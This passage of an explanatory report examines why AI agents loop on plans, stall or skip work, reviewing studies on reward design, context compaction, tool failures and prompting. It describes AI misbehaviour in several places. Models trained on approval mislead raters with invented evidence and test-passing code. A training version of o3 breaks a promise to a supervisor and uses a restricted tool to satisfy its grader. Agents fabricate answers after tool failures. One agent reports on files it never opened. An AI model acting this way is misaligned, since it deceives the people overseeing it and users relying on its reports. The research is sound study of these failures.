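With the WebGPT target of $L=156$ tokens, a 78-token answer gets a reward of 0.5 and a 156-token answer gets 1, regardless of content. AI judges preferred answers from the model trained on this reward to the original model's answers 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on the learned reward. On RLCD, the length reward did slightly better than the learned reward, with 64% against 63%.

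The judges may have shared the bias towards length, but that can't fully explain their preferences. They preferred the longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model only 48% of the time, although it was longer on average than the answers of the model trained on length. Training for length must also have changed something else about the answers, perhaps making them more descriptive.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and raters had three minutes to judge it. In the other, it wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to test it. Approval rose in every case, but correctness barely changed:

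| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model based on general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model based on ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

On the questions, the models learned to invent or select evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. On the programs, their code became less modular and harder to read, but it passed the few simple tests that raters tended to write. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

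This complicates the second premise, because training didn't always produce orderly text. The models learned whatever satisfied the check. They wrote persuasive prose when raters read arguments, and obscure code when raters ran a few tests. The reward caused this behavior, since models that Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness became more accurate and misled raters far less often.

### From chat answers to agent work

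Neither experiment gave the models tools, so neither can show whether a model that learned to write long answers will also write a plan instead of editing a file. Singhal's and Wen's models are also much weaker than the agents of late 2026, which have had a lot of other training. A direct test would count an agent's planning loops before and after preference training on ordinary chat.

Li, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, made a comparison that bears on the question. They trained small agents with a search tool and a code tool in two ways. One group got its reward for the final answer. The other got its reward when a judge model decided that the agent had made all the tool calls the question needed, with penalties for repeated and faulty calls. (The paper calls this skill "planning", but it means choosing and making tool calls, not writing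 plans.) These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Measure | Reward for the answer | Reward for tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Complete tool use, normal questions | 69.6% | 82.7% |
| Complete tool use, hard questions | 44.4% | 54.5% |
| Answers that match a reference, separate test | 45.2% | 51.6% |

Rewarding the answer also did not increase agents' tool use during training, so an agent graded only on its final text may not learn to do the work behind it.

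However, the two groups of agents differed in more than their rewards. Agents rewarded for answers also had to learn to write them, while a separate model wrote the answers for the other group. The first two rows measure almost exactly what that other group was rewarded for, so the reference answers are the fairest comparison. Li and colleagues also studied skipped work rather than planning loops.

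### What the graders of agent work see

According to Li and colleagues, most data from real business use has no answer that a program can verify, so developers typically score the final answer with a reward model. In their test on 925 human-labelled runs, a judge that scored the final answer agreed with the labels 65.3% of the time, and one that scored the tool calls agreed 74.6% of the time.

That supports the fourth premise for work such as answering questions and writing reports. Even the better judge was given a record of actions, not the state of a database or an order. Judge models can also give too much credit to agents' claims, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found when they checked theirs by hand.

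For bug fixing, the premise is mostly false, because a program can run the tests and a well-written report won't make them pass. None of these papers establishes how much of the leading developers' agent training relies on reports and how much on tests. If most of it relies on tests, the argument explains little about coding agents, but it could still explain a lot about agents that write research reports.

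### Models that side with their grader

A model can also learn to work out what its grader will reward and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model trying to satisfy its grader behaves the same as one trying to help the user whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

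The researchers therefore gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented articles and textbooks in which the grader rewards one style of code and the user prefers another. The second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Neither copy saw these preferences in its prompt, where it might have recognized a test. The shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the grader gap as

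$$\text{gap}=\text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f)-\text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

where $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the model's output has feature $f$. In both cases, the user or developer wants the reverse of what the grader wants. If one copy writes in style $f$ 80% of the time and the other 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which focused on capabilities and had no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour trended upwards during training. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership. The models had become more responsive to graders specifically, not to authority in general.

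In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could finish the task only by using it. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

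These results make part of the reward explanation more plausible, because they show that a model's behaviour on a new task can depend on what it believes a grader rewards. An agent that believes its grader reads reports might put its effort into the report. But the late version of o3 broke its promise in order to finish the task, which is the opposite of a planning loop. Whether reward-seeking leads to more planning or less therefore depends on what the model believes its grader checks.

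Højmark and colleagues didn't test planning loops, and they studied model versions that OpenAI never released. But they report that early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs of the same tendency, speculating about what a grader probably checked and adapting their output to it.

### A rival explanation from outcome rewards

Training can also lengthen a model's output without anyone preferring long text. Many developers have used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to train reasoning models on checked results. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer $i$ gets a reward $R_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

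$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If half the answers are right, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Each right answer gets $A=1$ and each wrong one gets $A=-1$. Training then makes the tokens of right answers more likely and those of wrong answers less likely.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found a flaw in the next step. GRPO divides each answer's value by the answer's length, so the penalty per token for a wrong answer is

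$$\frac{-1}{200}=-0.005\quad\text{for 200 tokens},\qquad \frac{-1}{2000}=-0.0005\quad\text{for 2,000 tokens}$$

Each token in the long wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty that each token in the short one gets. Training therefore discourages short wrong answers more than long ones, and the wrong answers that remain tend to be long. Training also favors short right answers over long ones, because a short right answer gets ten times as much encouragement per token.

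The correction is to divide by the same constant for every answer. Here is the comparison with a constant of 2,000:

| Wrong answer | GRPO, per token | Corrected, per token | GRPO, total | Corrected, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | −0.005 | −0.0005 | −1 | −0.1 |
| 2,000 tokens | −0.0005 | −0.0005 | −1 | −1 |

With the correction, a wrong answer can no longer dilute its penalty by being longer. (Liu and colleagues also drop the division by the standard deviation, which would halve every corrected figure in this example.)

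They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with both versions. With the original formula, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. The correction prevented this continued growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter on test problems. Answers still grew somewhat as the model improved, so the flaw doesn't account for all of the extra length. Five popular open-source implementations of PPO, an older training method, contained the same division by length.

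Later work supports the mechanism. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a model that learned from right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than one that learned only from right answers. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that the pressure toward longer outputs is greatest on hard questions, where most answers are wrong, and lasts until the model can solve most of them. Some developers also favour length on purpose. Ren and colleagues take long successful answers as a sign of deeper reasoning, so they give less weight to questions where no successful answer is longer than the average failed one, or extra weight to hard questions where at least one is.

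All of these experiments used question answering rather than agent tasks. If a developer applied the uncorrected formula to whole agent runs, each token in a failed run with 50,000 tokens of plans and notes would get a tenth of the penalty it would get in a failed run with 5,000. That follows from the arithmetic, but none of these papers measured it. Developers have also known about the problem since early 2025 and have had several fixes available.

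The two explanations make different predictions. If models write too much because readers liked it, the extra text should look thorough and appear in successful and failed runs alike. If the cause is the division by length, the extra text should be concentrated in failed runs and need not appeal to readers.

### Do outcome rewards punish empty plans?

One objection to the argument is that outcome rewards should remove the habit, since an agent that plans without making an edit gets no reward. Agents, including those in the AI Village, have also stalled less as developers have come to rely on such rewards.

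The objection is a good one for coding, but outcome rewards have two gaps, one of which concerns tasks that the agent always fails. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at fixing a bug and one succeeds. GRPO scores each attempt against the group's mean reward, so the success gets about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and no attempt is penalized. An agent could therefore write plans on every attempt at an impossible task, and this training would never discourage it.

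The other gap concerns runs that succeed. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same value. If an agent fixes auth.ts and also writes three unnecessary status reports, training encourages the reports along with the fix. Dividing by length weakens that encouragement in longer runs but doesn't reverse it. An agent could therefore learn to finish tasks while still producing busywork.

The improvement in newer agents is also weak evidence against the argument as a whole. If graders who saw only text caused planning loops, switching to graders that run tests should have reduced them, which is roughly what happened. General gains in ability should also have reduced them. The improvement does make it less likely that old preferences for long text still influence coding agents much.

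### Pressure to be brief

Developers also have reasons to make models write and think less. Long responses cost more, but Aditya Singhal told Nolan that models pushed too far towards brevity quietly do less than the user asked. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio made a similar point about training models to save computing power.

This objection may be compatible with the argument. In Nolan's example, the agent opened 11 of 80 files but reported on all of them, so its report looked thorough even though it had done very little work. An agent would have reason to do this if graders read its report and its developer paid for the tokens.

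The best-known case of skipped work is an audit of Claude Code that Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, published on GitHub in April 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quotes the post as saying that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering." The analysis is also available from benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, with a note that Claude produced it from the user's own data. It covers 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April:

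| | 30 Jan to 12 Feb | 13 Feb to 7 Mar | 8 to 23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Reversals such as "oh wait" per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |

The agent increasingly edited code without reading it first, which is almost the opposite of searching endlessly. Visible reversals rose at the same time, so an agent can skip research and still repeatedly change its mind in its output.

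The audit also reports that a program for catching phrases such as "should I continue?" fired 173 times in 17 days after 8 March and never before. This contrast is less reliable because the program may not have been running before then. The user added each phrase after a specific incident, and the audit describes the program as unnecessary in the earlier period. The total of 173 also doesn't match the audit's breakdowns, which add up to 149 across its five categories and 176 across its daily counts.

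The early figures are based on far less work than the later ones, since the percentages imply about 1,160 edits in the first period and 14,900 in the third. The user also increased the number of simultaneous sessions from 1–3 to 10 or more, and worked on more projects. Even so, a fall from 6.6 reads per edit to 2.0 is large, and Anthropic confirmed that some of its changes had made the product worse.

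Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, rejected the audit's suggestion that hiding the model's reasoning from users had reduced it. He pointed instead to two changes in settings. Anthropic's later explanation lists three causes, only one of which he had mentioned:

| Change | In effect | Fit with the audit |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides how long to think (Cherny only) | From 9 February | Reads per edit fell from 5.2 that week to 2.8 the next |
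| Default reasoning effort drops from high to medium (both) | 4 March to 7 April | Most of the decline came earlier |
| A bug deletes earlier reasoning on every turn after a long pause (Anthropic only) | 26 March to 10 April | Covers only the last week of data |
| An instruction limits text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 (Anthropic only) | 16 to 20 April | Starts after the data ends |

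Cherny dates the effort change to 3 March. In a summary of the affair, Nolan names the attempt to make the model concise as a cause of the laziness. Anthropic did measure a 3% drop on one evaluation from that attempt, but the attempt can't explain the audit's findings, because the audit's data ended two weeks before the attempt began. The change of 9 February fits the timing best, but it coincided with the launch of Claude Opus 4.6, so part of the early data probably comes from an older model.

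The case therefore isn't good evidence that rewards for brevity cause skipped work. The changes Anthropic admits to were a setting, a bug and an instruction, and it could reverse all three within weeks without retraining the model. They do show that settings and instructions can change an agent's behavior, so anyone who suspects the model's training should first check whether the scaffold has changed.

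### An experiment that would decide

The clearest test would start with identical copies of one model and train them as agents on the same tasks, with the same tools and budget. Only the grades would differ:

| Group | What decides the grade in training |
|---|---|
| Report | A judge model reads the agent's final report |
| State | Hidden checks test the task state |
| Noisy state | The same checks, with random errors as frequent as the judge's |

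The third group is necessary because a judge that reads reports makes more mistakes than a good set of tests, and unreliable grades alone might produce unfocused agents. If the judge wrongly accepts 25% of failed runs and rejects 10% of successful ones, the noisy checks should make random errors at the same rates.

The researchers would train each group twice, once with GRPO's division by length and once with the correction. They would give all six sets of agents new tasks and measure how much of each run consists of planning or summarizing loops, and how many checks pass per dollar. Some of the tasks should be impossible, because outcome rewards don't discourage empty plans on tasks that always fail.

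If the report group loops more than the noisy-state group under both formulas, grading by report is a cause. If the agents trained with the division loop more in every group, and mainly in failed runs, the formula is a cause. Both could be causes. If all six sets loop equally often, the cause is probably something else, such as the scaffold or the tasks.

This design tests the effect of grading during agent training, but not whether a habit from chat carries over to agent tasks. To test that, the researchers could train another copy only on people's preferences between chat answers, give it the agent tasks, and compare it with the original. A first version needn't be very expensive, since Li and colleagues worked with models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, but models this small might not behave like the leading ones.

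A developer could also adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues to an agent it has already trained. It would train one copy on invented documents in which graders score the written report and users want finished work, and another copy on documents in which graders score the finished work and users want the report. The tasks would need a budget too small for both a full report and a complete fix, so that the agent has to choose between them.

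## Checking the agent's context, notes and tools

People who run agents usually can't retrain the model, but they can change what it reads and which tools it can call. A capable agent may write instead of acting because it seems to be running out of context, because its history is full of its own plans, because a summary dropped what it had tried, or because it lacks a tool or permission.

### Wrapping up early

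The best-known account of agents wrapping up early is Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), which describes how the company reworked its coding agent for that model in September 2025. When Sonnet 4.5 estimated that it was near its context limit, it summarized its progress and hurried to finish, taking shortcuts or leaving tasks incomplete even with plenty of room left. Cognition calls this "context anxiety". The model's estimates of how many tokens remained were very precise but consistently too low.

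The model also wrote unrequested files such as SUMMARY.md and CHANGELOG.md, especially near the limit. It sometimes used more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem. In the auth.ts job, such an agent might find the faulty expiry check, write SUMMARY.md and recommend starting a new session even though it had 60,000 tokens left in the current one.

An instruction at the start of the prompt didn't stop the model from wrapping up early, so Cognition repeated it at the end. Cognition also turned on a context window of a million tokens but capped use at 200,000, after which the model behaved normally.

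This is one company's observation, without published counts. But the remedy is informative because it increased only the room the agent appeared to have, while the agent could still use only 200,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes a mechanism that may explain why it worked. The company's servers send Sonnet 4.5 the size of its window at the start and the number of tokens left after each tool call. With Cognition's settings, that number would presumably never have fallen below 800,000. The countdown doesn't explain the underestimates, though, since it should have given the model the right figure.

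Anthropic saw the same behaviour in its own long coding runs. Compaction wasn't enough to prevent it, so the scaffold cleared the context completely and started a new agent with a handover file. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the next model tried, Claude Opus 4.5, no longer showed the behaviour, and that the resets had become "dead weight".

Anthropic's 2026 guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5* describes rare cases in very long sessions where this later model still suggests a new session, offers to summarize and hand over, or trims its own work. This usually happens when the scaffold shows the model a countdown. Anthropic's servers no longer send one to Fable 5, but they still do for Sonnet 5. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* still recommends telling the model not to stop just because a session is long. Neither guide gives a rate for this behavior.

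*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models gave up on a puzzle by claiming the solution was too long to complete, but the models answered each puzzle in a single reply. Six models tried to solve the Tower of Hanoi, which takes $2^n-1$ moves with $n$ disks, and judge models checked the replies for such claims. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave up for this reason in 73.4% of its failures, Sonnet 4.5 in 10.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 5.1%. Anthropic doesn't list Sonnet 3.7 among the models that receive a countdown, so the behaviour doesn't seem to require one.

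Igbinedion and colleagues found that accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower when a model's output expressed this worry, after controlling for the model and the number of disks. This doesn't establish how much the worry itself lowered accuracy, because a puzzle counts as wrong if the model gives up on it.

To test whether an agent is looping because it seems to be running out of context, an investigator can compare what the agent writes about its remaining context with the scaffold's token count. The investigator can then resume a copy of the run with the countdown hidden, or with a larger context window and the same cap on use. If the agent returns to work, the apparent shortage was probably the cause. If the window really is almost full, writing notes is sensible.

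### A history full of plans

A language model continues text in a way that fits what came before, so developers put worked examples in prompts for it to imitate. An agent's earlier replies can unintentionally have the same effect. If its last six replies are revised plans, a seventh plan fits the pattern better than an edit to auth.ts.

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent that played Pokémon. When its context grew well past 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of forming new plans, although the model accepts more than a million tokens. Google calls this observation anecdotal.

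In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for this copying inside models by measuring attention, which is how strongly each new token draws on each earlier one. The fifth token of a reply, for example, drew unusually strongly on tokens near the fifth position in earlier replies.

They also compared ways of managing the history in eight environments, including mazes, household tasks and a shopping site. One method kept everything. Another deleted all but the latest exchange whenever the history reached twelve. A third did the same but added a summary of what it deleted.

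| Model | Full history | Cleared | Cleared, with summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.6 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

The figures are average scores out of 100. Clearing old replies helped all three models, and adding a summary brought no further improvement. Wan and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit of summarizing comes from removing those replies. But GPT-4o mini did better with its full history on the household tasks and the shopping site. The models are small or old, and the scores don't measure how often agents wrote another plan instead of acting.

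A likely sign of this problem is a new plan that copies the headings and wording of earlier ones even though a test result has changed. A developer can check by deleting the agent's old plans and status messages from a copy of its context, while keeping the user's instructions, the tool calls and their results. Unlike the fresh-context test, which removes nearly everything, this removes only the suspected text. Because it also shortens the context, the developer needs a second copy as a control, with the plans left in and about as many tokens of old, irrelevant tool output removed. If the agent acts only in the copy without its plans, the plans were probably keeping it from acting.

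If a scaffold edits earlier messages, Anthropic's servers may reject a request to Fable 5.1 or drop the reasoning that came after the edit. A fair comparison therefore requires removing the old reasoning from every copy of the history, including the one with the plans left in.

### Summaries that lose what the agent tried

Removing history can also cause repetition, because the agent may no longer have a record of what it did. *DeLoop* tested this on 300 compacted histories from Qwen3-8B, using two versions of each, with and without the latest completed tool call and its result. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples when the record was there and 48.8% when it wasn't.

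The share of runs with at least one exact repeat rose from 29.0% with the full history to 57.3% with summaries. Simply cutting off old text was worse, with repeats in 65.3% of runs and a task success rate of 18.0%, compared with 31.7% with the full history. The tasks differ from those of Wan and colleagues, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. An agent that has to count servers needs to know which ones it has visited, while an agent in a maze may need little more than its current position.

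In *DeLoop*, summarization began at 4,096 tokens, a tiny fraction of a current context window. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, also repeated itself more with summaries than with its full history, by a factor of 2.9. But that figure compares all its full-history runs with only the summarized runs that were long enough to trigger compaction, and longer runs give a model more chances to repeat itself.

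Including a record of past actions in an agent's summaries doesn't necessarily stop it from repeating them. Qwen3-8B still repeated calls in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs with such a record. Training it to avoid repeats cut the share from 57.3% to 6.1%, but its success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. For this model, repetition was mostly a sign of failure, not its cause. The same training helped the larger Qwen3-32B more, raising its success rate from 37.7% to 44.8%.

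In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, MiniMax-M3, on tasks in simulated apps. They paused runs at 590 compactions and continued each run twice from the same task state, once with the recent history intact and once with the new summary. The summary led to about 11 more blocked or failed first actions per 100 continuations. It also led to more repeated lookups, mainly from the second action onwards.

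Summaries can also make it harder for an agent to recognize that it has finished. Min and colleagues resampled the agent's last decision in completed runs. With a context budget of about 2,000 tokens, the agent ended the task in 44.6% of samples with a summary and 66.6% with the full history. An agent that has already fixed auth.ts might start investigating it again.

In research tasks, keeping only a summary can instead lead agents to answer early. In a web research test by Wan and colleagues, agents that kept only a summary answered before their step limit 63.7% of the time, compared with 29.3% for agents whose history was cleared. The summary-only agents' early answers were also less accurate, scoring 37.4 on average against 56.0.

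Measuring only whether agents finish their tasks can hide the extra work they do after losing context. In *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?*, Liu (2026) gave agents planning tasks with a limit of 24 turns and shrank their context to a fifth by dropping old turns. GPT-5.5's calls to look up information rose from 21.0 to 63.9, while its completion rate went from 80% to 85%, a difference that could easily be chance. Restoring the dropped information removed about half of the extra lookups. Liu found no such increase in ALFWorld, where agents can observe what they need directly.

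A second reading of auth.ts therefore isn't a sign of looping if compaction removed the file's contents in between.

*Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that compacting an agent's context at fixed intervals often interrupts a subtask and erases details the agent still needs. Waiting until the window is nearly full leaves outdated and mistaken text in the context for longer.

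For scaffolds that write their own summaries, Anthropic recommends that a Fable 5.1 summary preserve six things:

- problems that came up and how the agent handled them
- approaches it considered, tried or set aside, and why
- requests, decisions and constraints, stated exactly
- where the work stands
- what is still open or promised
- details that would be hard to reconstruct, such as names and numbers

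The agent's own notes may not be enough. When Cognition relied on Sonnet 4.5's notes alone, performance fell, partly because the model paraphrased the task and left out important details.

An investigator can test whether a summary is causing a loop by searching the full trajectory for the first time the agent did the thing it is now repeating. If that was before the compaction, the investigator can add the missing fact, such as "session.ts is unrelated to the failures", to a copy of the context and resume the agent from there. If the repetition stops, the summary probably caused it. If it continues, the agent isn't using the information it has. This test works even when part of the summary is encrypted, as in Codex.

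### Missing tools and permissions

An agent that lacks the tool it needs can still write, so it may describe the action instead of taking it. BabyAGI did this when it had no way to look up the weather. Tool problems don't explain every case, since the developer in *Agents yield plans instead of answers* sometimes saw "I will now" replies when no tool was missing or failing.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately broke real tools in 2,100 runs with four models. They used 30 tasks, each with another route to the answer. This is how the runs ended for two of their nine faults:

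| Fault | Correct answer | Made-up or wrong answer | No answer, or an admission of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system denies permission | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| The tool returns only part of the data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |

Partial data was more dangerous because the agent had no sign that the call had failed. In one run, the agent added up half the rows of a sales table and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. After a refusal, most agents gave no false answer. Kaynar and colleagues call that outcome an honest failure, but the category includes runs that produced no answer. Some of those agents may have kept announcing what they would do, so we can't tell from the figures how often a refusal leads to a planning loop.

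Signs of a tool problem in a trajectory can include a failed or refused call just before the agent stopped acting, or plans that mention a tool it doesn't have. The agent's own explanation of a failure needs checking. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) describes models that blame a permission or policy restriction when nothing in the tool's description suggests one.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) distinguishes tools that could never achieve the goal from a necessary tool that keeps returning errors. A developer has to add a capability in the first case and repair something in the second. In both cases, the correct response in the benchmark is to report the problem. Under the scoring instructions in *UniACE* (2026), an agent may also use a valid workaround, or complete what it can and explain the rest. It fails if it pretends to call a missing tool or says nothing about it.

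The quickest test is to make a harmless call to each tool through the scaffold, with the agent's own permissions, because a tool that works in the developer's terminal may still fail for the agent. For the auth.ts job, the test could be creating and deleting an empty file in the same folder. The developer also needs to compare the result with the real file or database, since a call can return only part of the data without an error.

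### Changing one thing at a time

When Anthropic tried to simplify its scaffold for long coding runs, an engineer first removed many parts at once. The results got worse, and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. Removing one component at a time worked better, and the same approach suits a stalled run:

1. Test the tools and look up the real token count, since both checks take minutes.
2. Copy the context and task state at two points, just before the loop began and several steps into it.
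3. From each point, run ten continuations of up to ten steps without changing anything. Count how many include a useful action, because the agent may recover without help.
4. Make one change from the table, run ten more continuations, and undo the change before trying the next.

| Change | What must stay the same | Likely cause if the agent now acts |
|---|---|---|
| Repair or add the tool or permission | The whole context | The agent couldn't act |
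| Hide the countdown or show a larger window | The history and the cap on use | The agent seemed to be running out of room |
| Add the fact that the summary dropped | The rest of the summary, and the tools | Compaction lost something the agent needed |
| Delete the agent's old plans and reports | The user's instructions and the tool results | The history encouraged more plans |

If a change made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 2 useful runs out of 10 and 8 out of 10 would appear only about 2% of the time. A rise from 3 to 5 is very weak evidence that the change helped.

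The two starting points are necessary because what starts a loop may not be what keeps it going. Suppose the agent writes six plans because it has no permission to edit auth.ts. Granting permission just before the first plan may be enough to prevent the loop. After the sixth, the agent may keep planning even with permission, because its context is now full of plans. A test starting there needs to both grant permission and remove the plans.

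If none of these changes helps, the cause may be a standing instruction that asks for plans, or a habit of the model itself.

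## Getting the agent to act

When the tools work and the context isn't what keeps the agent from acting, the easiest thing to change is the wording of its instructions. Changing how often the agent plans takes a little more work, adding rules to the scaffold takes more still, and training takes the most. Any of these changes can also make an agent do something it shouldn't.

### Rewording the instructions

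Sometimes an agent fails to act because of how the request is worded. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, "Can you suggest some changes to improve this function?" may get only suggestions, while "Change this function to improve its performance" gets an edit.

Standing instructions can also make an agent stop early. In its guide to prompting the Codex models, OpenAI tells developers to delete any instruction to announce a plan or send status updates, because these can make the model stop before the work is done. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that most scaffolds end the run when the model replies without a tool call. The advice is partly out of date, since elsewhere in the guide OpenAI allows developers to ask for updates from gpt-5.3-codex and later models.

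The prompt OpenAI supplies with the guide includes the rule "Unless asked for a plan, never end the interaction with only a plan." Each run should end with an edit, or with a named blocker and a question about it. Before finishing, the agent must mark every item in its plan as done, blocked or cancelled. If it keeps rereading or re-editing the same files without progress, it should stop and summarize.

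The newest models still need similar instructions. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, which covers models current in late 2026, includes a prompt for when a reply is about to end in a plan, a suggested next step or instructions for the user. The prompt tells the model to take those steps itself if it has the authority to. Anthropic's guides for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 include comparable prompts.

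| Model | What the developer has seen | Suggested instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | When the user's intent is unclear, it may propose a next step and wait | Make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and continue |
| Claude Fable 5 | It can overplan on ambiguous tasks, and deep in a long session it occasionally ends with "I'll now run X" | Act once there is enough information |
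| Claude Fable 5.1 | On complex unattended jobs, it sometimes describes the next step instead of taking it, or asks permission for work the user already requested | The user isn't watching, so do whatever the last paragraph promises |

Anthropic reports that for Fable 5.1, the sentence about the user not watching produces much of the effect. Its guide for Fable 5.2, the latest model in the series, also has a section on finishing long tasks.

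These are developers' observations of their own models, and neither company publishes how often the behaviour occurs or how much the instructions reduce it. The companies also give conflicting advice. Anthropic recommends asking Fable 5.1 for progress updates because the model can work silently for minutes, whereas OpenAI warned that such requests could make its earlier Codex models stop. Developers therefore need to test an instruction that works on one model before using it on another.

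Instructions don't change some of an agent's habits. In Anthropic's tests, telling Fable 5.2 to answer without deliberating didn't stop it from thinking when the effort setting was medium or higher. Anthropic recommends lowering the setting instead.

### How often to plan

*Learning When to Plan* treats planning as something that has to pay for itself. Let $V(c,p)$ be the reward an agent can expect in situation $c$ if it follows plan $p$. A new plan is worth making if its expected improvement over the old one exceeds its cost:

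$$\mathbb{E}\left[V(c,p_{\text{new}})-V(c,p_{\text{old}})\right] > C_{\text{tokens}}+C_{\text{latency}}+C_{\text{noise}}$$

Rewriting the plan adds text and takes time, and changing course too often also does damage. In the auth.ts job, a fourth version of the plan written without a new test result offers almost no improvement and may send the agent in a different direction.

The researchers tested this with Llama 3.3 70B, an open Meta model from 2024, on Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements. They prompted the model to plan at fixed intervals and ran 100 games for each interval:

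| When the model planned | Average score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning at every fourth step and lost most of the benefit. Even planning at the best interval gained less than one achievement per game over never planning, and it used about 21 times as many tokens.

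In a second test, the model had to find a route through a partly visible network. The agent that planned at every step doubled back most often, which fits the idea that constant replanning makes an agent reverse its decisions. The agent that never planned also doubled back a lot.

The best planning interval depends on the model and the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the route-finding test the more it planned, perhaps because the test was too easy for it to need plans. All these models also ran without built-in reasoning, whereas Fable 5.2, at high effort, reasons before almost every reply. Planning every four steps is therefore not a rule for current agents.

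Telling models to plan only when necessary worked badly; they tended to plan always or never. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, was then trained first on example games in which another model planned at varying intervals, and then by reinforcement learning. It scored 0.387, beating the much larger model, and used 1,714 tokens, 85% fewer. A version trained on the same games with the plans removed scored 0.298. Without the example games, a model trained to plan scored lower than one trained to act directly (0.210 against 0.274).

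Penalizing planning text made the trained agents plan less but had little effect on their scores. An agent that has learned a task well may not need to write its plans down.

When an agent can't be retrained, tying replanning to events is a sensible substitute. Anthropic suggests telling the model to choose an approach and revisit the decision only if new information directly contradicts it. OpenAI's Codex prompt has the agent skip the planning tool on roughly the easiest quarter of tasks and update a plan after finishing a step.

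### More actions in place of more thinking

Some agents stop too soon because they haven't looked at enough. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai et al., 2025) compared two ways of using extra tokens on such an agent. It tested Gemma 3 12B, a small open Google model, on 62 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites, with up to 30 steps per task.

One experiment made the agent act longer by waiting until it declared a task complete and then asking it to think again. In one case, the agent had stopped when it saw the right address on the page. When asked again, it noticed that the task was to change the address and went to click the button. The experiment made the agent think longer either by telling it to keep reasoning before each action or by sampling several actions and taking a majority vote.

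Asking the agent to check again raised its success rate from about 23% to at least 28%. Spending a similar number of tokens on thinking raised it by less than three percentage points. Shen and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the new information the agent gets from extra actions. The advantage is plausible but small, since five points on 62 tasks is about three tasks. Repeated requests to check also led the agent to replace some correct answers with wrong ones.

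They then trained the same model on websites with different limits on the number of steps. These are the success rates on two full benchmarks:

| Training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Limit of 10 steps | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Limit of 30 steps | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Limit that rises from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

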